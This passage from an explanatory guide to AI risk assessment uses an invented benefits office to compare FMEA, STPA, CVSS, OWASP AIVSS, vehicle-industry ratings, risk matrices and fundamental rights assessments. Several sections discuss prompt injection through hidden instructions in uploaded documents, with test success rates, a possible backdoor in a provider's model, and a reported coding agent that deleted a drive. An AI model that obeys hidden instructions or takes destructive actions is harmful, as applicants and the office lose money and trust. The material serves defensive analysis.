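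The accuracy figures exclude some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored early scores for patients without a blood count, and so left out those who developed sepsis in the first hour, before they had a blood count. At Michigan these patients made up 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model detected 60 per cent of the remaining 69.9 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all cases.

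Neither study measured how many patients were harmed. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, long after the failure was discovered.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from reliability engineering. The analyst goes through the system step by step and asks how each step could go wrong, what would cause it, what would follow and how anyone would notice. In the version that Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe, each failure receives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) how likely the failure is, and detection (D) how hard it is to notice. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

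RPN = S × O × D

The table shows part of an FMEA for the benefits office, with invented scores.

| Step | Failure | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract text from a scan | Program misreads a handwritten date | Valid rent confirmation looks expired; household waits | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Check by hand | Caseworker trusts the extracted date and refuses | Household loses its money; error enters the training cases | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
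| Sort the application | Model does not recognise a new type of contract | Household waits | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Send the payment order | Connection breaks | All payments arrive a day late | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

The office would start with the handwritten dates. It could show applicants the extracted date on the web form and ask them to correct any error before they submit. If that lowered the detection score from 8 to 3, the risk priority number would fall to 126. The office should still look separately at the wrongful refusal, because it is the most severe failure in the table even though its number is not the highest. Other versions of FMEA use different factors. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts the method to agents and multiplies severity by probability and exposure.

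Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because it was designed for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at known rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same cause keeps producing them until someone changes the design. If the extraction program confuses day and month, it will do so on every form that uses the unfamiliar order. The occurrence score then depends on how many such forms arrive, and it could rise suddenly if a large landlord changed its template. Pan and colleagues think engineers can still use FMEA for AI if they reinterpret its terms and include failures between components. The list of failures would be useful to the office even if the scores were little more than guesses.

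Analysts should be especially careful about multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. Suppose the office had a second model read every handwritten or translated application. If each model misread 6.5 per cent of them and their errors were independent, both would misread only 0.4 per cent, or about 42 applications a year. But a smudged date is likely to confuse both. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so the real number could be much closer to the 650 that one model would misread alone.

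### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents often happen without any component failing. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars were carried on ferries in Washington State, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry service came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

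The analyst first lists the losses, such as a household losing its home because benefits arrive late, and then draws who controls what and what feedback they receive. At the invented office, the model controls payments and the queue, caseworkers control the outcome of hand checks, and managers control staffing and the order of the queue. The analyst then asks when each control action would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen, which the table shows for the office's decision to release money.

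| How the action is unsafe | Example at the office |
|---|---|
| Omitted | An entitled household receives nothing because its application is waiting for a document that nobody has asked for |
| Given | Money goes out on a claim that the applicant has already withdrawn |
| Mistimed | Money arrives after the rent is due |
| Ended wrongly | Monthly payments stop on a fixed review date although the household is still entitled |

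Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose many people apply in December and the model rightly sends 3,000 doubtful applications to the queue. Caseworkers take them in order of arrival, as the managers intended, and decide every one correctly. A household with rent due on 1 January is not paid until 20 January and receives an eviction notice. An analyst who used FMEA to check only whether each step worked would find nothing wrong. With STPA, the analyst would derive a requirement for the whole system, for example that no entitled household may wait past its rent date. The office could meet this requirement by sorting the queue by rent date or by paying a provisional amount.

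*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to Avola, a program that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola follows legal rules that people wrote into it and does not learn from examples. Eight people from the city administration, the ombudsman's office and civil-society organisations contributed to the study. In one scenario, a database contains outdated information about a resident, and Avola recommends a refusal. The caseworker approves it, believing that a program that simply applies the law cannot be wrong.

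In another scenario, the city treats each complaint as a separate case, so nobody notices that many have the same cause or asks the developer for a correction. In its own assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights, the city recorded that it did not track error metrics, so it would struggle to show that neither scenario had happened. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in that assessment, and no caseworkers or developers took part, so the study identifies plausible failures but does not show how likely they are.

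### What each method finds

Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to an image generator for artists. Using FMEA, they identified 22 ways a filter could fail during the preparation of training data, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. Using STPA, they identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the engineers to use.

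The same researcher led both analyses, so the two lists were not independent. She or he spent about 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage. Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found and many others, at lower cost. But they advocate the method and refer to presentations at workshops devoted to it. The difference in focus is less controversial. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also describes FMEA as a method for individual components and functions that does not start from the undesired event.

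FMEA gives the office a ranked list of failures and requires it to consider how anyone would notice each one. STPA is better at finding delays, missing feedback and conflicts between people who are all doing their jobs, but it does not estimate likelihood. The office could begin with STPA, using the office's list of affected people to define the losses, and then apply FMEA to the steps it can measure, such as text extraction. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), STPA can inform early design and is also useful for systems already in operation. Both methods depend on what the analysts think to include, so if nobody mentioned rent dates, neither analysis would include the December delay.

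### Telling a failure from an attack

After a harmful error, the office will want to know whether someone caused it deliberately. The model's answer alone seldom settles this, since a hidden instruction and a smudged date can both lead to "check by hand". An investigator needs the original document, the extracted text, the office's standing instructions, the version of the model, its answer and any later decision by a caseworker. Pan and colleagues recommend similar logs for agents, detailed enough to reconstruct an event even if the organisation has to protect sensitive content. The office also has to keep old versions of its model, or nobody can repeat the decision.

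With these records, the investigator can rerun the application, changing one thing at a time. If the error disappears when the investigator removes a sentence that was invisible on the page, that sentence probably caused it. An invisible instruction to a language model is also strong evidence of intent. If the error disappears when a handwritten date is replaced with a typed one, the handwriting is the more likely cause. The investigator should run each version several times, as in an attack test.

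Patterns across many cases can also help distinguish accidental errors from attacks. Accidental errors tend to cluster around a type of document, a scanner or a software update, whereas attacks tend to cluster around a sender and serve that sender's interests. But accidental errors can cluster around a sender too. If a landlord's tenants all end up in the slow queue, the cause may be the landlord's bad printer. A failure can also turn into an attack, for example if an applicant finds out by accident that a certain layout gets claims paid and then uses it on purpose.

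Suspicious signs are weak evidence when attacks are rare. Suppose the office has 20 successful attacks in a year in addition to its 2,000 honest misreadings. If a sign appears in 90 per cent of the attacks and 5 per cent of the misreadings, it will appear in 18 attacks and 100 honest misreadings. An office that accused everyone with this sign of fraud would be wrong about 85 per cent of the time.

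The office should correct a wrong decision before it finishes the investigation, but who is responsible depends on the cause. An attacker is to blame for an attack, though an office that knowingly left the vulnerability open shares the blame. If there was no attacker, responsibility lies with the provider, the office or both. A provider that promised reliable handwriting recognition would bear much of it. If the provider had approved the model only for typed documents, the office would be responsible for using it on others. Once the office has measured an error rate of 6.5 per cent, it can no longer call the next misreading unforeseeable. If an applicant was overpaid, the cause also determines whether the office made a mistake or the applicant committed fraud, and the office has no basis for an accusation if it cannot tell which from its records.

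## Rating how likely and how serious a finding is

The tests at the invented office produced very different findings. Hidden instructions got a doubtful claim paid in 12 of 200 tries, the model misreads 2,000 applications a year, and nobody has been able to search the provider's model for a backdoor. The office cannot address them all at once, so the analyst ranks them by estimating how likely and how severe each event is. Security engineers have published several scoring systems for this, most of them designed for ordinary software or machines.

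### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

The best-known rating method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that helps security incident teams. Under version 4.0, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), an assessor answers eleven questions. Five concern the attack: where it can come from, whether the attacker must get past built-in protection, whether success depends on particular conditions, what access rights the attacker needs and whether another person has to do something. The other six concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in systems beyond it.

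The scores are based on expert judgment, not measured losses. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers, including some optional ones, into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and converted the resulting order into numbers. Experts therefore consider vulnerabilities with a score of 8 worse than those with a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical.

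The eleven answers produce a base score for a reasonable worst case, which users can then adjust to their own situation. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a score of 9.3 falls to 8.7 if a firewall protects the system, and to 7.7 if an intrusion prevention system also recognises the attack. If the user enters nothing about known attacks, the score is calculated as if attackers already have a working method, although according to the guide only three to five per cent of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits.

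The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NVD staff give a vulnerability the maximum score of 10.0 if its announcement contains no details, so a top score can simply reflect missing information. FIRST leaves financial losses and the number of customers affected out of CVSS and tells organisations to consider them separately.

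Many new vulnerabilities will have no score from the database. Since 15 April 2026, its staff have added scores only for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited or that affect federal or critical software, according to *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026). Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the likelihood that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days, as *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) explains. It covers publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, so it would not cover a weakness in the office's own combination of model and instructions.

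### Where AI fits badly

If the analyst uses CVSS to rate the hidden instructions, the score goes up because the attacker can send a document over the internet and needs neither special access nor help from staff. But CVSS has no place to enter the 6 per cent success rate. FIRST's definition of attack complexity excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. The question about particular conditions does cover attacks that may need repeating, but its only answers are "none" and "present", so an instruction that works 6 per cent of the time would get the same score as one that works 60 per cent of the time.

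Severity is just as hard to score. One wrong payment is a limited loss of integrity, but an assessor could also call it direct and serious, which would raise the score. CVSS has a value for harm to people, but it covers only physical injury, so it would not apply to a household that loses its home.

CVSS also has an optional entry for the effort needed to respond to a vulnerability, ranging from changing settings to replacing hardware. The entry does not affect the score, and it has no option for a flaw that no response can remove. The office can make prompt injection succeed less often or limit the damage when it does, but it cannot install an update that eliminates it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that the probabilistic nature of AI systems makes their vulnerabilities harder to classify and repair.

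Analysts have nevertheless tried to use existing scores. When a threat to a language model has no entry in the public catalogue, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) borrows values from similar conventional flaws and records the reasons. The result can depend heavily on the scoring system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated one set of threats with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's general risk rating, and found six critical threats under OWASP's method but none under CVSS.

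*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied four scoring systems to 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The scores hardly varied, and the researchers concluded that fixed categories such as those in CVSS suit these attacks poorly. However, three language models assigned the scores and the researchers then reviewed the reasoning, so some of the uniformity may come from the way language models assign scores. And if the attacks were about equally severe, similar scores would be correct.

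AI companies have begun to develop their own scales. Microsoft has a separate category for attacks that manipulate a model's individual answers without changing the model, and also considers how easy an attack is. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, modelled on CVSS, on 30 June 2026 and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Such a scale would be of limited use to the benefits office because its applicants never talk to the model.

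### OWASP's scoring system for agents

In March 2026 OWASP published version 0.8 of AIVSS, which adapts CVSS to AI agents. The assessor starts with the CVSS base score B and adds an uplift U for properties that could make an attack on an agent worse:

U = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + U) × M

F is the sum of scores for ten properties of the system, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The properties include acting without human approval, access to tools, control through ordinary language, variable output, memory and the ability to modify itself. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if there is no known method. M is 1 without effective protective measures, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

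Suppose the hidden instructions at the invented office have a medium base score of 6.0. The model releases money without approval and takes its instructions in ordinary language, and each property scores 1. Tools, variable output and poor traceability score 0.5 each, which makes F 3.5. The office's testers have shown that the attack works, so T is 0.97. The uplift is 4 × 0.35 × 0.97, or about 1.4, so the final score without protective measures is 7.4, which is high.

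If a caseworker had to approve every payment, F would fall to 2.5 and the score to 7.0, which is still high. If the assessor instead counted the approval as a strong protective measure, the score would be 4.7. The safeguard can therefore appear to have little effect or a large one, depending on where the assessor enters it.

Variable output raises the score, which is reasonable because variable behaviour is harder to test and predict. But the variability may also be why an attack works only 6 per cent of the time, and the formula does not include the measured success rate. Because of the lowest value of M, a vulnerability with a base score of 10 cannot score below 6.7, however good the protection. OWASP calls this limit provisional and intends to revise it as organisations report their experience.

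OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores or read meaning into differences within a severity band, because a step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. This advice is sensible, but the reason for it also casts doubt on the AIVSS formula, which adds and multiplies numbers of the same kind.

The system's most useful advice for the office concerns vulnerabilities with a low base score and a large uplift. In OWASP's example, a vulnerability's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 because of what the agent can do. Fixing the technical flaw would then achieve little, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent. The benefits office could likewise cap the payments that the model can release on its own, which would reduce the damage from hidden instructions nobody has discovered yet.

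### Attack feasibility in the vehicle industry

Carmakers rate attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles. The analyst rates the impact on road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), from negligible to severe. The analyst also rates how feasible the attack is, from very low to high, and combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

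The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility but does not prescribe one. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares them. The most detailed method adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies these points to hidden instructions at the invented office.

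| What the attacker needs | Gang finds an instruction within a month | Gang needs up to six months | Someone has published a working instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Inside knowledge | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | High |

This method suits AI better than CVSS in one respect, because a defence that slows attackers improves the rating. But the points for time jump from 4 to 17 between one month and six, so a rough guess about the gang's progress can move the rating from high to low. A single publication can also reverse the rating immediately. Breier and Hou found the same instability in ratings of attacks on vehicle electronics. An attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a security check could receive any of the four ratings, depending on who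 the attacker was and whether someone had already published the method. For an attack with major impact, the risk value ranged from 1 to 4.

The simplest of the three methods considers only where the attack comes from. It rates the feasibility of any attack over a network as high and that of any attack requiring physical access as very low. Every hidden instruction sent through the office's web form would therefore get the top rating, even if the model followed almost none of them.

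Breier and Hou mention earlier work on machine-learning models for automated driving that concluded no single value can express an attacker's effort. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the risk to machine-learning models, records the attacker's time, computing resources and number of steps separately from the damage, such as loss of accuracy. The benefits office could similarly report success rate, effort and cost per success side by side.

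### How often real attacks happen

None of these scores measures how many attacks the office should expect in a year, and public records don't provide that number either. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI vulnerabilities into 29 groups using more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms that includes privacy violations, attacks and cases of people relying too much on AI. The database can show what kinds of harm have occurred, but calculating a rate would also require the number of systems in use and the number of attacks that failed or went unreported.

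Other collections have similar limits. MITRE ATLAS uses case studies to illustrate techniques, and an entry in the vulnerability databases behind OWASP's 2026 list may describe a flaw that no criminal has used. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, and journalists prefer striking cases, so some types of attack may look more common than they are.

Successful fraud is likely to be underreported. Suppose attackers use hidden instructions to get six false claims paid at the invented office each year. If staff discover one in ten of these and report one in ten of their discoveries to a public database, it will receive about one report every 17 years. So an analyst who finds no reports from benefits offices cannot conclude that the attack is rare.

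Sceptics can point to the gap between the attacks shown in research and those recorded in practice. In 2023, Musser and colleagues reported only some evidence that real hackers were exploiting the newer kinds of models. Three years later, prompt injection still had too few recorded incidents to reach OWASP's top ten on numbers alone. Only a small share of ordinary software vulnerabilities have known exploits, which also suggests that attackers ignore most of the weaknesses available to them.

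Others argue that agents have made the older evidence a poor guide. By March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues had reported attacks under real-world conditions. In its 2026 scoring system, OWASP argues that companies increasingly use agents in sustained operation and that attacking these agents takes little technical skill, because many attacks are written in ordinary language. Attackers can also use their own agents to turn a published description into a working attack. For these reasons, OWASP sets T to 0.97 by default, treating a demonstrated attack almost as seriously as one already in use.

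These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but OWASP's examples do not establish how often attacks happen. One is a security company's 2025 demonstration of how to extract calendar data through an AI assistant, which was research. Another is experimental malware that uses AI models to rewrite itself and avoid detection, but an attacker using it does not have to target an AI system. OWASP also cites a December 2025 report about a Google coding tool that accidentally deleted an entire drive. Agents can clearly do serious damage, with or without an attacker, but the benefits office cannot use these examples to estimate the number of attempts for its calculation.

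Both views fit the evidence if one concerns whether attacks happen and the other how often. Attacks on AI can no longer reasonably be dismissed as a laboratory problem, but there is still no reliable rate for a particular attack on a particular type of system. Musser and colleagues' workshop expected attacks to be most common where they offered a clear financial gain or a strategic advantage to a state. A system that pays out money on the basis of a letter offers a clear financial gain, so the office should not assume that it will face almost no attempts.

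### Where risk matrices go wrong

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a number that sets the priority. Suppose the invented office scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

| Score | Events per year | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 | Under 10 euros |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 99 euros |
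| 3 | 10 to 99 | 100 to 999 euros |
| 4 | 100 to 999 | 1,000 to 9,999 euros |
| 5 | 1,000 or more | 10,000 euros or more |

The office expects six successful frauds a year at 5,000 euros each, which score 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, for a product of 8. It also expects 2,000 misreadings a year at 10 euros each, which score 5 and 2, for a product of 10. The misreadings therefore rank higher in the matrix, although the frauds have a higher expected cost of 30,000 euros a year, compared with 20,000 for the misreadings.

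This reversal happens because the categories are coarse. Six events and 5,000 euros are both high in their categories, while 2,000 events and 10 euros are near the bottom of theirs. The frauds' cell would also hold both a single event costing 1,000 euros and nine events costing almost 90,000 euros in total. The vehicle standard, which has fewer levels, has a similar problem. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), risk value 3 covers a moderate impact with high feasibility, a major impact with medium feasibility and the most serious impact with low feasibility.

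Multiplying the scores adds another error. In this matrix, 2,000 events a year at 5 euros each and 20 events a year at 500 euros each both cost 10,000 euros a year, but the first gets a score of 5 and the second a score of 9. The numbers 1 to 5 are only labels for categories, most of which are ten times as large as the one before, so their product has no fixed relation to the loss. Adding the scores would remove this discrepancy but not the reversal, since the misreadings would still score higher, 7 to 6. The risk priority number in failure mode and effects analysis has the same weakness.

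A matrix can still be useful for a quick first sort, especially when nobody has figures and the main aim is to get a team to discuss its assumptions. The office should then investigate findings in neighbouring cells together and ignore small differences in score. Once it has estimates in events and euros, it should calculate with those directly.

### What the office could lose

The expected yearly loss from fraud is the number of attempts times the success rate times the cost of each success. With 100 fraudulent documents a year, the invented office would lose:

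100 × 0.06 × 5,000 = 30,000 euros

Correcting the misreadings costs 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 euros, so fraud seems to be the more expensive problem. However, the three numbers in the fraud calculation are not equally reliable. The office knows roughly what a false claim costs, and it estimates from its tests that the success rate is between about 3.5 and 10.2 per cent. The figure of 100 attempts is a guess, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

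| Attempts per year | Loss at 3.5% success | Loss at 6% success | Loss at 10.2% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,750 euros | 3,000 euros | 5,100 euros |
| 100 | 17,500 euros | 30,000 euros | 51,000 euros |
| 1,000 | 175,000 euros | 300,000 euros | 510,000 euros |

Uncertainty about the success rate changes the estimated loss by a factor of about three, while uncertainty about the number of attempts changes it by a factor of 100. More attack tests would reduce only the uncertainty about the success rate. The office would learn more by searching last year's documents for hidden text, for example by comparing the extracted text with the text visible on the page.

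The search should cover all the documents. If 100 of the 100,000 applications contained an attack, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one, and there would be a 37 per cent chance of finding none. Suppose a program searches every application and finds 40 with hidden instructions. At a success rate of 6 per cent, the expected loss from these 40 attempts would be 12,000 euros. The true number of attempts and the expected loss could be higher, because the program would miss instructions written in plain sight.

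The number of attempts can also change with the success rate. A phrase that works attracts further attempts, so both numbers could rise. A good defence might also reduce the number of attempts by persuading the gang to try elsewhere. Last year's count is therefore only a starting point for estimating next year's.

### Reporting the uncertainty

To help the head of the office decide whether to pay for protection, the analyst can compare the cost of each measure with the range of losses. A label such as "high risk" or a score of 7.4 gives little help with this decision. Each fraud attempt costs the office 300 euros on average, which is 6 per cent of 5,000 euros. A measure that costs 2,000 euros a year and stops all the fraud is worth buying even at 10 attempts a year. An equally effective measure costing 15,000 euros a year pays for itself only above 50 attempts, so the office needs a better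 estimate of the number of attempts before it decides. Fraud costs more than the misreadings once there are more than about 67 attempts a year.

Giving the range and the reason for it is more honest than giving only the middle figure. The analyst could write:

Hidden instructions got a doubtful claim paid in 12 of 200 tests. With 100 attempts a year, the office would lose about 30,000 euros. It does not know how many people try this, so the annual loss could be as low as 3,000 euros or as high as 300,000. Searching last year's documents for hidden instructions would narrow this range more than further tests would.

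If the head of the office wants a single figure, the analyst has to assign a probability to each number of attempts. Equal probabilities for 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts give an average of 370 attempts and a loss of 111,000 euros, nearly four times the middle estimate. Most of that average comes from the worst case, so the result depends largely on the probabilities chosen. The report should include who chose them and why.

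Muhammad and colleagues recommend simulation because fixed scores make AI risk look more stable than it is. A computer draws thousands of possible values for each uncertain number and calculates the loss each time. This is useful when several numbers are uncertain at once, and it shows how often the loss would exceed the office's budget. But the analyst chooses the range for each number, so if the range for the number of attempts is a guess, the results of 10,000 simulated years still depend on that guess.

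The analyst should rate the possible backdoor in the provider's model as "unknown", because there is no measured success rate or credible estimate of the number of attempts. A blank or a zero would make the backdoor look harmless, while a 10 would imply evidence of danger that the analyst doesn't have. The analyst should also add what the office can calculate, such as the most the model could pay out before a caseworker noticed. The calculations in euros cover only the office's own money, so the harm to a household from a landlord's hidden instruction needs a separate entry.

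## Using the findings in an ethical risk assessment

An ethics board has to judge whether the benefits office may impose risks on other people. The board cannot judge this from the office's expected losses alone, so the analyst must also show whom the risks could harm and how badly.

### Two definitions of risk

Security engineers and lawmakers define risk somewhat differently. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), includes both meanings. It defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and a note links this risk to threats that exploit vulnerabilities and cause "harm to an organization". It also includes the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity and does not limit whose harm counts.

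The choice of definition can reverse the office's ranking. Fraud costs the office about 30,000 euros a year and the misreadings cost it 20,000, so fraud comes first if only harm to the organisation counts. Suppose each of the 2,000 misreadings also delays an applicant's money by six weeks. If a million taxpayers share the loss from fraud, each pays three cents. Few people would consider that worse than 2,000 households going without income for six weeks, so the misreadings come first under the AI Act's definition.

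The misreadings might not even appear in a cybersecurity assessment. CEN-CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI as resilience against malicious third parties, and a smudged date on an honest form involves no such party. They acknowledge that attacks can harm health, safety and fundamental rights, and state that the standard does not replace other requirements for protecting those rights. Copying the security team's ranking into the ethics file would be a mistake. The analyst can instead report the effect on the office in euros alongside the delay for applicants in weeks. Combining the two into one number would require putting a monetary value on a week without rent money, and the board should see who set that value.

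### Who bears the risk, who gains and who decides

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes a three-step method meant to supplement the usual study of probability and severity. The analyst first identifies who bears the risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles, and finally examines individual benefit, distribution, rights and power. The table shows the first step for the invented office.

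| Group | Risk they bear | What they gain | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the office | Criticism if the system fails | Lower staff costs | Whether to use the model |
| Provider | Loss of the contract | Licence fee | The model's design and updates |
| Caseworkers | Blame for wrong decisions | Less routine work | The outcome of hand checks |
| Taxpayers | Cost of fraud | Cheaper administration | Nothing directly |
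| Applicants with typed documents in the official language | Delay in 1.5% of cases | Usually faster payment | Nothing |
| Applicants with handwritten or translated documents | Delay in 6.5% of cases | Usually faster payment | Nothing |
| Person in hiding whose address is in someone's file | Disclosure of the address | Nothing | Nothing |

For the second step, the analyst can use seven questions that Hansson developed with Hélène Hermansson. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) explain the questions and apply the approach to small nuclear reactors in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*. They point out that one person can have two or all three roles. The next table answers the questions for the office.

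| Question | Answer at the office |
|---|---|
| How far do those who bear the risk benefit from it? | Most applicants get their money sooner, but the person in hiding gains nothing |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful, since a tenth of the applications account for a third of the misreadings |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes, for example through advance payments during a delay |
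| How far do those who bear the risk decide on it? | Applicants have no say |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | Only if the office publishes its error rates |
| Are there some whom nobody can inform or include? | Probably the person in hiding, and young children |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's risk? | Yes, through lower staff costs |

Two combinations of roles should concern the board. The person in hiding bears a risk but gains nothing and has no say, and the head of the office saves money by exposing others to delay. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat the question of whether decision-makers profit from other people's risks as a test of trustworthiness, because those who do may lose credibility. The head's decision is not necessarily wrong, since saving public money is part of the job, but there is good reason for someone with no interest in the savings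 to review it.

Hansson also considers subsidiary roles, such as those of experts. The analyst has one of these roles, so the board should know whether the office or the provider pays for the analysis and who can change the report.

### Weighing, distribution, rights and power

The third step begins with individual people. Suppose that before the office introduced the model, everyone whose claim was in order waited three weeks for the money. Now they wait one week if the model reads the application correctly and seven if it does not. The expected wait is:

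Typed documents: 0.985 × 1 + 0.015 × 7 = 1.09 weeks

Handwritten or translated documents: 0.935 × 1 + 0.065 × 7 = 1.39 weeks

On average, applicants in both groups get their money sooner than before, which is a strong argument for the model. But a household that can manage for four weeks without the money was safe under the old system, and now has a 1.5 or 6.5 per cent chance of being unable to pay the rent. Getting the money two weeks sooner in most years would not make up for an eviction. The board therefore needs to see what applicants and charities told the analyst about how long households can manage.

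The risk is also unevenly distributed. Applicants with handwritten or translated documents wait longer on average and face a long delay more often. Many people with translated documents are migrants, so the difference may be unlawful discrimination. The office could pay an advance on the benefit to anyone who has waited three weeks, which would remove most of the harm without changing the model. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand mention the objection that paying people to accept a risk can look like bribery. An advance largely avoids this objection because most recipients are entitled to the money anyway.

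In the rights analysis, the board asks whether some rights should prevail even if other people would gain from overriding them. Faster payment for thousands of applicants is a poor reason to endanger someone hiding from a violent partner. The office could remove the addresses of anyone other than the applicant before the text reaches the model, unless it needs them to decide the claim.

The power analysis concerns who could change the arrangement. An applicant cannot switch to another benefits office the way a dissatisfied bank customer can often switch banks. The office selects the model, runs the queue and handles initial complaints, while the provider controls much of the information about the model. Publishing error rates would help applicants only if someone outside the office could also act on their complaints.

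### Rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and certain private deployers to carry out a related exercise, the fundamental rights impact assessment, before they first use a high-risk AI system, such as one that evaluates whether people are eligible for public benefits. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

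The AI Omnibus, an EU law amending the AI Act, postponed this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems like the office's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reports that the law kept the required assessments despite pressure to weaken or abolish them. But deployers may refer to their data protection assessments, and EDRi worries that this could narrow the required assessments to data protection. At the benefits office, a narrower assessment would probably cover the secret address but could miss the rent arrears.

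The European Commission is preparing a questionnaire for these assessments and has asked for comments on the draft (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Whatever form the questionnaire takes, the office's answers will be incomplete if they describe only the system's intended use. The analyst should add the test results under the matching headings. For example, the landlord's hidden instructions belong under possible harm, with the tenant's household as the affected group.

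The law does not tell the office how to combine its findings on different rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. If the office did use numbers, and rated severity 4 for the right to social assistance and 1 for three other rights, the average would be 1.75, which looks mild even though one right was at the highest level. Adding more rights that the system hardly affects would lower the average further.

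*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released free software for such assessments. It rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Software like this can remind staff to consider each right, but they still have to supply the facts and judgements.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, its own method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users first study the system's context, including whether AI is a suitable solution. They then engage with the people it may affect, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. They judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it is reversible. A six-week delay would rate as less severe if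 the office could pay the money later and the delay had caused no other harm, such as an eviction, that a later payment could not undo.

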